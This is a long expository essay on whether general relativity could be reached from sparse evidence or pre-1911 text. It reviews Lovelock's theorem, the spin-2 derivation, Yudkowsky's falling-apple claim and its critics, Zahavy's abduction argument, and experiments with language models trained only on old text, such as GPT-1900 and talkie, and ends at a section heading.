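Suppose a physicist in 1915 thought Nordström's theory five times as probable as Einstein's because it was simpler. If Mercury's motion was ten times as likely under general relativity as under Nordström's theory, Einstein's theory would become twice as probable as Nordström's. But the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had proposed that dust near the Sun was pulling on Mercury. If this made the motion only three times as likely under general relativity, Nordström's theory would still be ahead by five to three. Nordström's initial advantage depends on measuring simplicity by the number of potentials. Einstein considered a theory without preferred coordinates simpler in a more important sense.

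The reddening of sunlight by gravity could not distinguish general relativity from Nordström's theory, because both predict the same shift. The *Introduction to Volume 9* of Einstein's collected papers describes the evidence before the eclipse of May 1919 as something like a tie, with Mercury in favour of general relativity and the apparent absence of the redshift against it. The eclipse observations then showed that starlight bends, which excluded every version of Nordström's theory but not other theories with a ten-component field. *Conformal transformations and Nordström's scalar theory of gravity* (2010) finds that no version of Nordström's theory predicts any bending.

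### Two later arguments that the equations had to be these

In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved a theorem that makes Einstein's equations look almost inevitable. Suppose that one side of the field equations describes only the geometry of a four-dimensional spacetime. It must be built from the metric and its first and second derivatives, hold in all coordinates and automatically conserve energy and momentum. Lovelock showed that it must then have the form

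$$a\left(R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}Rg_{\mu\nu}\right) + b\,g_{\mu\nu},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Agreement with Newton's theory fixes $a$, and $b$ gives the cosmological constant. Nothing else is free.

Several of these conditions would have seemed natural in 1911. Newton's field equation has second derivatives, and physicists expected energy and momentum to be conserved. The difficult assumption is that the metric alone describes gravity, with no fixed structure behind it. Nordström's theory avoids Lovelock's conclusion because it fixes the paths of light in advance, and the Entwurf theory avoids it because its equations don't hold in all coordinates. Others, such as the theory Carl Brans and Robert Dicke proposed in 1961, add a second gravitational field. Lovelock's theorem therefore removes most of the uncertainty from the last step, but it doesn't explain how anyone would arrive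 at its premises.

The other argument starts from flat spacetime. Particle physicists classify fields by spin, which describes how a field's components change when the coordinates rotate. A massless field produces a long-range force like gravity, and its spin determines what it acts on. A spin-0 field is a scalar like Nordström's, which does not deflect light. Electromagnetism has spin 1 and makes like charges repel, so spin-1 gravity would push masses apart. A spin-2 field, which has the ten components of a symmetric tensor, attracts and acts on all forms of energy, including light.

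But the field also carries energy, so it has to act on itself. Adding this effect changes the equations, and the change contributes more energy, which requires a further correction. When physicists make all the corrections consistently, they add up to Einstein's equations. The flat spacetime they started with can't be observed on its own, because it appears in the equations only in combination with the gravitational field, and rods and clocks respond to the combined, curved geometry. Richard Feynman taught gravity this way.

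Pitts quotes the physicist Hans Ohanian's estimate that, without Einstein, others would have found general relativity by this route about twenty years later. Pitts also thinks the route resembles Einstein's own physical reasoning, which relied on Newton's theory, electromagnetism and conservation. He is more cautious about what the derivation means, because physicists still dispute whether it makes curved spacetime fundamental or merely convenient. The derivation also doesn't completely fix the theory, because a spin-2 field with a very small mass would have different equations. Since 2010, such theories have again looked potentially viable.

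The classification that makes spin 2 an obvious candidate came from quantum theory in the 1930s, so it would not be in a 1911 library, and Einstein could not have used it. But he did find the starting point in 1912, when he wrote the weak-field equation in his notebook. This is the equation for a massless spin-2 field, but he gave it up because it made space curve.

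## Arguments about whether so much could follow from so little

Einstein took eight years to get from the equivalence principle to the field equations of general relativity, although most of the ingredients were already in print. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, thinks that an ideal reasoner could have considered the theory after seeing almost no evidence. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that a language model could not invent it even with everything Einstein had read. Both argue from principle rather than from experiments.

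### General relativity from three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a civilisation, with an average IQ of 140 and plenty of time, that receives a coded message from another universe. The message arrives as flickering stars, one bit a second, in instalments of 4,194,304 bits (about half a megabyte) ten years apart. After the first instalment, physicists have two rival theories. The second supports the theory that the message shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The third shows how the objects' motion changes, and the physicists have to make major revisions to their proposed laws. From the fifth onwards, the instalments look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

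Yudkowsky then claims that in our own universe, a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might not prefer the theory to Newtonian mechanics, but would have it "under direct consideration". He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

Three frames are the fewest that can reveal acceleration. If the apple is at heights $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ in frames separated by a time $\Delta t$, its acceleration is

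$$a \approx \frac{y_3 - 2y_2 + y_1}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

At 30 frames a second, the top of this fraction is about 1.1 cm for a falling apple, which a webcam could easily detect.

The case for the claim is that the laws of physics are short. Yudkowsky appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis. A program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. The probability of some data $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

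$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is the computer that runs them. As data arrive, the reasoner discards every program that predicted something else, and the surviving programs keep their relative weights. General relativity would start with a fair chance, because its equations fit on one line and the definitions behind them on a page or so. Three uncompressed frames from a basic webcam contain about 22 million bits, far more than the theory.

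Yudkowsky accepts a limit on how much can be learned from data. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. If the reasoner expects a 1 with probability $q$, seeing a 1 eliminates $1-q$ of that probability and seeing a 0 eliminates $q$. The expected share eliminated is therefore $2q(1-q)$, which is never more than one half. He also accepts that repeated information doesn't count twice, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity uncorrelated with it.

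This last restriction applies to the falling apple. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by roughly $GM/Rc^2$, where $M$ and $R$ are the Earth's mass and radius, or about 7 parts in 10 billion. For 1.1 cm, the difference is 8 trillionths of a metre, much less than the width of an atom, so the two theories predict the same frames. If the program for general relativity is 100 bits (about a dozen typed characters) longer than the Newtonian one, its odds against Newton's theory start at one in $10^{30}$, and footage of more falling apples doesn't change them.

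This doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky, because he never says how probable a hypothesis must be to count as under consideration. Solomonoff's reasoner considers every program, including one for general relativity, before it sees the first frame. If that counts as consideration, the claim is true, but seeing the apple fall does little more than rule out worlds in which nothing falls.

### What the frames leave open

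The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 to a stronger version of the claim, in which three frames of an apple would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. He asks whether the frames give any reason to believe the equations. He acknowledges that the passage could merely mean that the reasoner would write down the equations while playing with mathematics, but points out that a monkey at a typewriter could do that too.

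He grants that a reasoner could learn a great deal from the first frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre shift more than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side as others appear on the opposite side. The reasoner could infer from this that it is seeing a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would let it detect acceleration too. After that, each new frame quickly becomes less informative, because the 21st mostly confirms what the first 20 showed.

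The frames don't show why the apple accelerates. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, objects might accelerate by nature, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the reasoner must assume an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple and establish that the force weakens with the square of the distance. Over a fall of one metre, an inverse-square force grows by about 3 parts in 10 million and an inverse-cube force by about 5, and no webcam can measure the difference.

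Two falling apples do not visibly attract each other, which even seems to count against Newton. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the force is about $2.7\times10^{-12}$ newtons. The resulting acceleration is about $2.7\times10^{-11}$ metres per second squared, ten times the figure titotal gives. A webcam still could not detect the attraction, because in ten seconds each apple would move little more than a millionth of a millimetre, and a gentle breeze pushes on it billions of times harder. To measure such a force in 1798, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus that shut out the wind.

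titotal illustrated his article with an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without any theory of gravity. A reasoner that had deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

His spaceship is in effect Einstein's accelerating lift, although he doesn't pursue the comparison. A reasoner couldn't tell gravity from acceleration using the frames, but if it asked why, it would have found the clue to the equivalence principle. It would still lack any evidence that light also behaves the same way under both.

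### Information, prior knowledge and search

The dispute about the apple mixes three limits on discovery, one of which is the information in the data. The amount of data matters less than whether rival theories make different predictions about it. A sentence reporting that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to within one part in 20 million is less than a kilobyte long, but it is more useful to someone looking for a theory of gravity than any amount of webcam video. The texts used to train a model on old physics contain thousands of such sentences, each summarizing an experiment designed to isolate one quantity.

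Records can also omit facts that a discovery depends on. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of William Farr, who found that deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak decreased with height above the Thames. Farr blamed bad air collecting on low ground. A machine trained on his figures might have predicted the next outbreak, but it couldn't have discovered a microbe in the water, because nobody had recorded one. General relativity is a more hopeful case, since physicists had already measured and published the facts Einstein needed.

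Prior knowledge is a separate limit. The length of a theory depends on the language in which one writes it. In a language that includes tensor calculus, general relativity is very short, while in one with only arithmetic and Euclid's geometry it needs a long list of definitions first. For any two programming languages $U$ and $V$, a theory's shortest descriptions differ by no more than a constant:

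$$|\ell_U(H) - \ell_V(H)| \leq c_{UV}.$$

The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. It hardly matters with unlimited data, but with three frames it can determine which theory ranks first. Yudkowsky relies on prior knowledge of this kind when he notes that Riemann invented his geometry before Einstein needed it. The people in his story have mathematicians too. A model trained on text up to 1911 would have Riemann's geometry and the tensor calculus, so it would start much closer to general relativity than a reasoner with only a camera.

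The remaining limit is the amount of computation the search requires. There are about $10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits, and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish running. Yudkowsky therefore has to assume infinite computing power when he describes the theoretical limit, and even the clever people in his story get ten years per frame. A real model can examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Good requirements shrink the search greatly, but the difficulty is then to find the right ones. Lovelock's conditions, for example, leave only two constants to choose in the field equations.

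### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy concentrates on this difficulty. He borrows the word "jump" from a letter in which Einstein described a leap from sense experience to axioms. His argument runs as follows:

1. Newton's theory of gravity made almost no wrong predictions, so a system that learns by reducing its errors had nothing to drive it towards a new theory.
2. Nobody can deduce the axioms of a theory, because deduction starts from them.
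3. To find them, a scientist therefore needs abduction.
4. In physics, abduction depends on simulated bodily experience, which language models lack.

Zahavy follows the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in distinguishing the kinds of inference by their premises and conclusions. Suppose someone knows the rule that dropped objects hit the floor of an accelerating lift. If they are told that a lift is accelerating, they can deduce that a pen dropped in it will hit the floor. If they didn't know the rule, they could infer it by induction after watching many pens drop in many accelerating lifts. If they know the rule and see a pen hit the floor, they can infer by abduction that the lift may be accelerating, though it could instead be standing on the Earth. Zahavy needs a broader sense of abduction, in which it can also produce a new rule.

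Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump. But he concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly deduce the rest, including Mercury's orbit. He also thinks that current systems could in theory catch errors like Einstein's belief that a weak, static field leaves space flat, by trying different subsets of the assumptions. He lists seven requirements that Einstein had settled on by 1913, and these have only 128 subsets, so a machine could check them all.

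With a cutoff at the end of 1911, this concession covers most of the task. By then a reader could find the equivalence principle, Einstein's suggestion that relativity should extend to accelerated motion, Laue's tensor for energy and momentum, and the Newtonian equation that the new theory had to reproduce. Zahavy describes another requirement on the list, that gravitational energy must itself produce gravity, as something Einstein deduced. The model would still need the idea that gravity is the curvature of spacetime. But Zahavy's main example of the jump is the equivalence principle, which the model could read. The only part of that example it would lack is the daydream about a man falling from a roof that led Einstein to the principle in 1907, because he described it later. Zahavy's argument therefore applies fully only to a model with an earlier cutoff.

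### Whether Newton's theory gave any sign of trouble

The claim about errors is aimed at a popular theory of discovery, which Jürgen Schmidhuber has championed, that scientists are looking for shorter descriptions of their data. Minimum description length, a practical relative of Solomonoff induction, makes this precise. It chooses the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to state the data $D$ with its help.

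A rough calculation supports Zahavy. Suppose astronomers had thought any extra turn of Mercury's orbit between −100 and +100 arcseconds per century equally likely. Their measurement of 45 ± 5 picks out one of 20 intervals, which takes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits to record. A Newtonian could therefore add the anomaly to the theory as a bare fact using only those bits, and attribute it to a hidden planet using a few more. General relativity makes those bits unnecessary but needs many more to define curvature. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass hardly changes the total, since it can also be stated in very few bits.

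One could answer that Einstein was compressing theories instead of data, by bringing inertia and gravity under one principle. Zahavy considers this and replies that the simplicity became visible only afterwards. Until then, Einstein's work grew more complicated, and a machine that seeks compression might patch Newton's theory instead. This is a good argument against a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but a weaker one against a search that keeps several unfinished theories and compares them later. A simple theory can also be wrong. Djajadikerta gives the example of J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model, in which electrons sit inside a sphere of positive charge. It was simple and agreed with what physicists knew.

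The argument has a more basic problem when applied to language models. A model trained on planetary positions would have had almost no errors left to correct under Newton's theory. But a language model is trained to predict text, and text from 1911 includes physicists' explanations of how Newton's instantaneous gravity conflicts with special relativity. The model can learn of the conflict from those explanations, even if Newton's theory predicts every planet's position correctly.

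Zahavy partly accepts this. He writes that Einstein was motivated by a clash between gravity acting at a distance and the field theory of electromagnetism. He thinks an AI system searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light is incompatible with Newton's absolute time, much as a program finds faulty code. But he insists that finding an inconsistency is different from resolving it.

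*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, by the physicists Michael Shalyt, Nathan Regev, Marin Soljačić and Ido Kaminer, suggests how a machine might also use contradictions to repair a theory. A model would propose temporary axioms, and symbolic software would work out their consequences. Each contradiction with the data or with another requirement would act like an error in training and prompt a change to the axioms. Shalyt and colleagues describe this as a future system and have not built it.

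The history of gravity suggests that such a system would get stuck choosing how to resolve the conflict between Newton's law and special relativity. Minkowski's small correction to Newton's law removed the conflict, and so did Nordström's scalar theory. The system would need further requirements to choose among the possible changes, and in 1911 it would have had no measurement of how gravity bends starlight to help.

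### Finding axioms without deducing them

By definition, nobody can deduce a theory's axioms within that theory, but an axiom of one theory may be a consequence of another. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) relays a public reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who points to the largely deductive spin-2 route to general relativity that Feynman taught. This shows that Einstein's thought experiment about a falling man was not the only way to reach the theory, although a model with a 1911 cutoff could not use the spin-2 route.

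A reasoner can also arrive at an axiom by guessing. In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai each replaced Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and worked out what followed. They did not deduce the replacement from Euclid, and they needed no new observation to make it. A program could make the same kind of change to any list of assumptions. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, doubts that language models can do this, because they recombine what they have read, whereas special relativity meant abandoning the existing framework. Yet dropping one assumption and keeping the others is easy. It is harder to know which of the thousands of assumptions in physics to drop, many of which had never been written down as assumptions.

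If guessing and checking can produce axioms, Zahavy's argument doesn't show that models are structurally incapable of finding them. The search might still take too long, depending on how good the model's guesses are.

### Whether abduction needs a body

Zahavy thinks Einstein's guesses were good because he could imagine physical sensations. Einstein imagined, for example, that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. Zahavy calls this use of imagined action "manipulative abduction", a term from the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani, and cites Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking.

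The mechanical part of the equivalence principle doesn't require any sensation, however. It follows from a change of coordinates. In a uniform field of strength $g$, a body of mass $m$ at height $x$ obeys

$$m\ddot{x} = -mg + F,$$

where two dots mean acceleration and $F$ is the force from other bodies. Gravitational and inertial mass are equal, so the same $m$ appears on both sides. If one measures height from a freely falling platform, with $x' = x + \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, the equation becomes

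$$m\ddot{x}' = F,$$

and gravity has disappeared. Newton stated nearly the same result in his *Principia* of 1687, as a corollary to his laws of motion. Einstein's bold step was to claim that it holds for all of physics, including light. No bodily experience could have taught him that. A ray of light crosses a lift three metres wide in ten billionths of a second, during which it falls by less than the width of a proton.

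This also casts doubt on Zahavy's proposed remedy, which is to give AI systems world models, learned simulations in which they can act and watch what happens. He mentions Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive environments. A simulation learned from video would show that all objects fall alike, but no visible trace of light bending. A programmer who built the simulation by hand would have to decide beforehand whether light bends in it.

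Text may also convey much of what a body would. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that people with bodies created the diagrams and notations of science, but that a reasoner can use them without having a body. A good notation makes hidden relations easy to see, as the coordinate change above does. Farmer focuses on what he calls identity abduction, the inference that two separately developed structures are the same. To count as identity abduction, a model's proposal must identify a match that the prompt did not contain and state exactly which parts correspond. The match must also have a consequence that others can check, and the checking must come after the proposal.

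Farmer's example is a model that received a diagram from a theory of gravitational memory, the lasting displacement that a gravitational wave leaves behind. The model proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the equivalence. Farmer offers this as proof that a model can make such a connection, but says it doesn't show a general ability. He has designed a benchmark, DAB-30, with blind trials and misleading alternatives, to measure how often models can do it. A single genuine case would refute the view that abduction always needs a body. But Zahavy's view is less strict, because he would accept a simulation and limits his claim to physics.

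Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may itself be an identity abduction, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as one quantity. They also summarise a warning from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues that a model can produce something that looks like abduction by imitating the many human explanations in its training text. The warning applies strongly to Farmer's example, because the training text may cover both fields widely.

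Puzzles with newly invented rules are less open to this objection. Zahavy himself describes the ARC-AGI grid puzzles as requiring an abductive leap, though without the bodily element, and leading models now solve most puzzles in the first two versions. If his description is right, language models can already perform a limited kind of abduction. They choose a rule for coloured squares, where a wrong guess is quick to detect, whereas a principle of physics may take years to test.

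### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda reject the need for a body but agree with Zahavy that something is missing. Their main example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that hot objects exchange energy with radiation only in packets of

$$E = h\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency of the radiation and $h$ is a new constant of nature. Classical physics implied that such an object would radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. On their account, Planck gave up a classical assumption because he could not tolerate that result, and no imagined sensation played a part.

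They argue that an error has to become costly before it can force a reasoner to abandon a rule. If $\varepsilon$ is the size of the error and $E_{\text{cost}}$ the physical cost of the computation, they require

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{cost}}}{\partial \varepsilon} > 0.$$

A language model uses the same energy to produce a true word as a false one, so it doesn't meet this condition. They cite as evidence experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin, who measured how evenly models spread probability over possible next words, a standard gauge of uncertainty. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered every question about established results, but only 17% of those that required extrapolating to unfamiliar conditions. Its uncertainty was almost identical in both cases.

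Planck's discovery is a good counterexample to the claim that bodily experience is necessary, but it doesn't illustrate Balani and Panda's own theory well. Planck had already found a formula that fitted new measurements of radiation, and was looking for a way to derive it. Classical physics predicted infinite energy, but the physicist Paul Ehrenfest coined the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" for this only in 1911, after Planck's discovery. The discovery therefore owed more to data, and less to the need to avoid an infinity, than Balani and Panda suggest.

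Balani and Panda's proof also doesn't support their conclusion that a model's uncertainty can't depend on whether a text demands extrapolation. They prove that uncertainty depends only on the model's weights, its settings and the text in front of it. But the difficulty of a question depends on its text too, so uncertainty could rise with difficulty in a well-trained model. It did not in the models Gamal Eldin tested, which are small or old by current standards. The penalty for an error also need not come from the energy used per word. If a program checks each answer and sends the model back to try again, mistakes require more computation. Balani and Panda propose to test whether hardware with the coupling they describe would produce better hypotheses, but they have not done so.

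### New frameworks and the choice of question

Shalyt and colleagues are more optimistic than Zahavy about machine creativity. They see no fundamental barrier to it, pointing to AI systems that have made surprising moves in Go and settled open conjectures in mathematics. They focus more on what kinds of discovery AI has made in physics, and sort discoveries into three categories.

| Category | What is new | Made by people | Made with AI |
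|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution or capability | Transistors | Predictions of protein structure and weather |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| C | A mathematical framework or principle | Calculus, field theory | None |

General relativity belongs in category C. Karl Schwarzschild's solution of its equations for the space around a star is closer to category A, although it led physicists to black holes. Shalyt and colleagues accept that such cases blur the boundaries between categories. They also observe that AI has developed in the opposite order to physics. People first predicted patterns such as eclipses, then found laws, then principles. Early AI programs searched for explicit equations, while the best-known recent ones make very accurate predictions without producing equations.

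The empty cell in the table is weaker evidence than it appears. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the turn towards prediction to what people have chosen to build and reward, so new frameworks are missing partly because few have been attempted. New frameworks are also rare among human discoveries, and physicists can take decades to recognise one, so the cell might still be empty even if a model had produced a promising candidate last year.

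Shalyt and colleagues think the gap exists because AI lacks the skill of choosing questions. New ideas are easy to produce, they argue, because a large enough search will generate any number of them. A good physicist can judge which ones are worth years of work, based on how hard they are to develop and whether they will lead to a test. Few people write down how they make this judgement, so models have little text to learn it from. Training may even make models worse at it, because developers reward answers that people find plausible. This pushes models towards the consensus, whereas a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most experts at first. Shalyt and colleagues would therefore train models to propose questions and to pursue an unpopular idea long enough to test it.

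Einstein's career fits this explanation quite well. He worked on gravity for years when few others thought it urgent. The first Solvay conference, which brought Europe's leading physicists to Brussels in 1911, was about radiation and quanta. He also kept going when his theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. But the same persistence kept him attached to the Entwurf theory for two years, so a model would also have to give up on a theory at the right time. It is easy to leave the skill of choosing a question out of an experiment by accident, because a researcher who asks a model for a better theory of gravity has already chosen the question.

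## Language models trained only on old text

Some researchers have begun to test these arguments directly by training a language model from scratch on documents from before a chosen date, then asking it about problems that scientists solved later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these vintage models, a phrase they credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans.

Prompting a current model to answer as if it were in the past would be cheaper than training one only on old text, and current models do this well. *Chronologic* (2026) compares how faithfully language models represent earlier periods. Kimi K3, a large modern model, had a dating error of 6.6 years, compared with 12.6 for a model trained only on text from before 1931. But Kimi K3's training data still includes the later discoveries. Disguising a discovery doesn't reliably solve this problem either, because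 a modern model may still recognise relativity from its algebra, as one did in the masked-name experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*.

Vintage models differ greatly in their cutoffs, and the cutoff determines what there is left for a model to discover.

| Model | Parameters | Old text, in tokens | Cutoff | Relativity in print by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 1900 | neither theory |
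| GPT-1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | 1905 | neither theory |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | special relativity, equivalence principle, Entwurf theory |
| Ranke-4B | about 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | depends on version |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | both theories |

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, which they present in *A Language Model from 1913*. The paper also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models by economic historians, and two smaller projects, Mr. Chatterbox and TimeCapsuleLLM. Mr. Chatterbox has 340 million parameters and was trained on Victorian British texts. TimeCapsuleLLM was trained on London texts from 1800–1875 and sometimes prints the words "Digitized by Google".

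None of the models in the table has the 1911 cutoff that Hassabis proposed. talkie's cutoff is 15 years after general relativity, so it can't rediscover the theory. A model with a 1913 cutoff could have been trained on the Entwurf paper, which already described gravity with a metric. GPT-1900 and GPT-1905 would have to derive special relativity first. According to mhla's *GPT-1905*, the GPT-1905 model's training text covers Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not special relativity or the photon.

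### Machina Mirabilis

In April 2026, Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher who publishes his models as mhla, reported on a project he called Machina Mirabilis. According to 张, he wanted to see whether a model trained on data from before 1900 could produce quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity.

Hla first trained GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens of general text, then on old physics books. Putting the physics last helps because a model retains more of the text from near the end of training. He then used 32,489 conversation pairs, with answers written by modern language models, to teach it to answer questions. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, he left out pairs with strong opinions, political positions or moral judgements out of keeping with the period, to keep the model focused on scientific inquiry.

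The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. mhla, in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, names the method as REINFORCE. If the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and receives a score $r$, REINFORCE moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

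where $b$ is a baseline, such as the average of recent scores. Answers that score above the baseline become more probable, and answers below it become less so. Hla used modern language models as graders.

In this stage the model received observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including black-body radiation, the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay, and had to work out why that physics failed. The selection was a considerable hint, because most physicists of the 1890s did not know which unexplained results would overturn a theory and which had ordinary causes.

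Hla tested the model on four problems:

- **Black-body radiation.** This was the problem that led Planck to propose packets of energy in 1900.
- **The photoelectric effect.** Light can knock electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but does not give each one more energy, whereas light of a higher frequency does.
- **Special relativity.** Physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it in 1887.
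- **General relativity.** Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift.

The model mostly failed. Hla compared the probabilities that it gave to classical and modern ideas, using the log odds

$$\log \frac{p(\text{modern idea})}{p(\text{classical idea})}.$$

These favoured the classical ideas, as one would expect from a model trained to predict nineteenth-century prose. This doesn't show whether the model could reach a modern idea by reasoning.

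Some of its written answers were more interesting. On the photoelectric effect, as 张 reports, it once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This resembles Einstein's explanation of 1905, in which light of frequency $\nu$ arrives in packets of energy $h\nu$. An electron that needs energy $W$ to escape from the metal can then leave with at most

$$K_{\max} = h\nu - W.$$

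The model's suggestion lacks the most important part, the link between a packet's energy and the frequency of the light. Its wording may also come from its training text. In the 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses, so the model could have applied a phrase about X-rays to ordinary light. That would still be reasonable to try, but it is a much smaller achievement than inventing the photon.

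When Hla described the lift, the model occasionally stated that gravity and acceleration were locally equivalent. In other answers it introduced irrelevant assumptions and lost track of the problem. Hla thought the model was probably parroting its training text.

Galileo wrote in 1632 that a passenger below deck on a smoothly sailing ship cannot tell whether it is moving, and later authors often repeated the example. A model that has read it many times could complete a story about a closed lift with a similar conclusion without understanding the principle. To test for this, one could also describe situations in which the passenger *can* tell the difference, such as a lift wide enough to span much of the Earth, where objects at opposite sides would fall in visibly different directions. A model that understood the principle would give a different answer for this lift.

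Even taken at face value, the best answers only state the equivalence principle when led to it, which is the easiest of the achievements that could count as deriving general relativity. Hla gave the model the lift scenario, so the answers could not show whether it would have proposed the principle unprompted. 张 reports that the occasional flashes of insight did not lead to anything further.

### How old and how capable GPT-1900 is

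The standard GPT-1900 base model, with 22 billion tokens, includes some data from after 1900, according to mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The extra physics books used for the reasoning models went up to 1905. Hla has since trained a separate version using only general and physics texts from before 1900.

The additional years matter more for some problems than others. By the end of 1904, Planck had published his energy packets, and Lorentz had published in English nearly all the equations that special relativity would reinterpret. Philipp Lenard had shown in 1902 that the electrons' energy in the photoelectric effect does not depend on the light's brightness. But the equivalence principle first appeared in 1907, so the physics books can't explain the model's answers about the lift. Those answers could only have leaked from the stray later documents or from the modern models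 that wrote the conversations and graded the answers.

GPT-1900 did poorly on independent tests of general ability. Luo and colleagues gave it and other models multiple-choice questions from school science tests, most of which offer four answers. Its base version answered 36.7% of the easier questions correctly and 23.9% of the harder ones, no better than guessing on the harder set. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that was trained on web text and has less than half as many parameters, scored 50.8% and 28.2%. Part of the gap may be because GPT-1900 is unfamiliar with modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test, on everyday activities, in the prose of around 1800, GPT-1900's accuracy rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

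GPT-1900 also had little space for reasoning. Its context of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, had to hold both the question and all the intermediate steps. Einstein's calculations with Besso on Mercury's orbit alone filled about 50 pages. A model this limited would probably have failed even if larger models could succeed.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes an even smaller experiment, on an earlier scientific revolution. A model with 110 million parameters was trained on text that placed the Earth motionless at the centre of the universe. It sometimes produced statements that the Earth moves, but never a coherent argument for this. Further training on geocentric astronomy made such statements rarer. Hla's extra physics books could similarly have taught GPT-1900 more physics while making it less likely to depart from accepted theory. However,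 the 110-million-parameter model was unstable, and its statements that the Earth moves could easily have been accidents of word order.

### talkie and its modern twin

talkie is a much larger model, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, who worked on OpenAI's early GPT models. Its training text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions up to the end of 1930, the date up to which works are out of copyright in the United States.

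Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages, so any difference between the two should come from the text. The twin did better on average, but the gap shrank by about half when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers, so a model can evidently learn these skills from old books almost as well as from the web.

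talkie knows less about the past than its reading might suggest. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic*, its chat version scored 22.6, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A current model has read many of the same old books along with a century of later writing about them, and it is probably far larger.

Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* to see how far talkie could anticipate the future. They measured its surprise in bits per byte. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, who ran a similar test, this is

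$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}},$$

where NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. If the score rises by 0.2 for a description 100 bytes long, the description has become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times less probable.

talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise is good evidence that the cutoff mostly worked. In Luo and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1, a modern model that has read about all the periods, was about equally surprised by events throughout. It is harder to say how much of the rise reflects the events themselves. A description that mentions television or a satellite would surprise a reader from 1930 because of its vocabulary, even if the reader had expected something of the kind to happen.

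The same measurement could help test for discoveries. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether vintage models can arrive at inventions made after their cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. For relativity, researchers could give a model with a 1911 cutoff a list of possible values for the bending of starlight and check which one it assigns the highest probability. It would be remarkable if the model favoured 1.75 arcseconds over Einstein's 1911 figure, although it could easily guess a single number from a list.

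### Learning Python from a prompt

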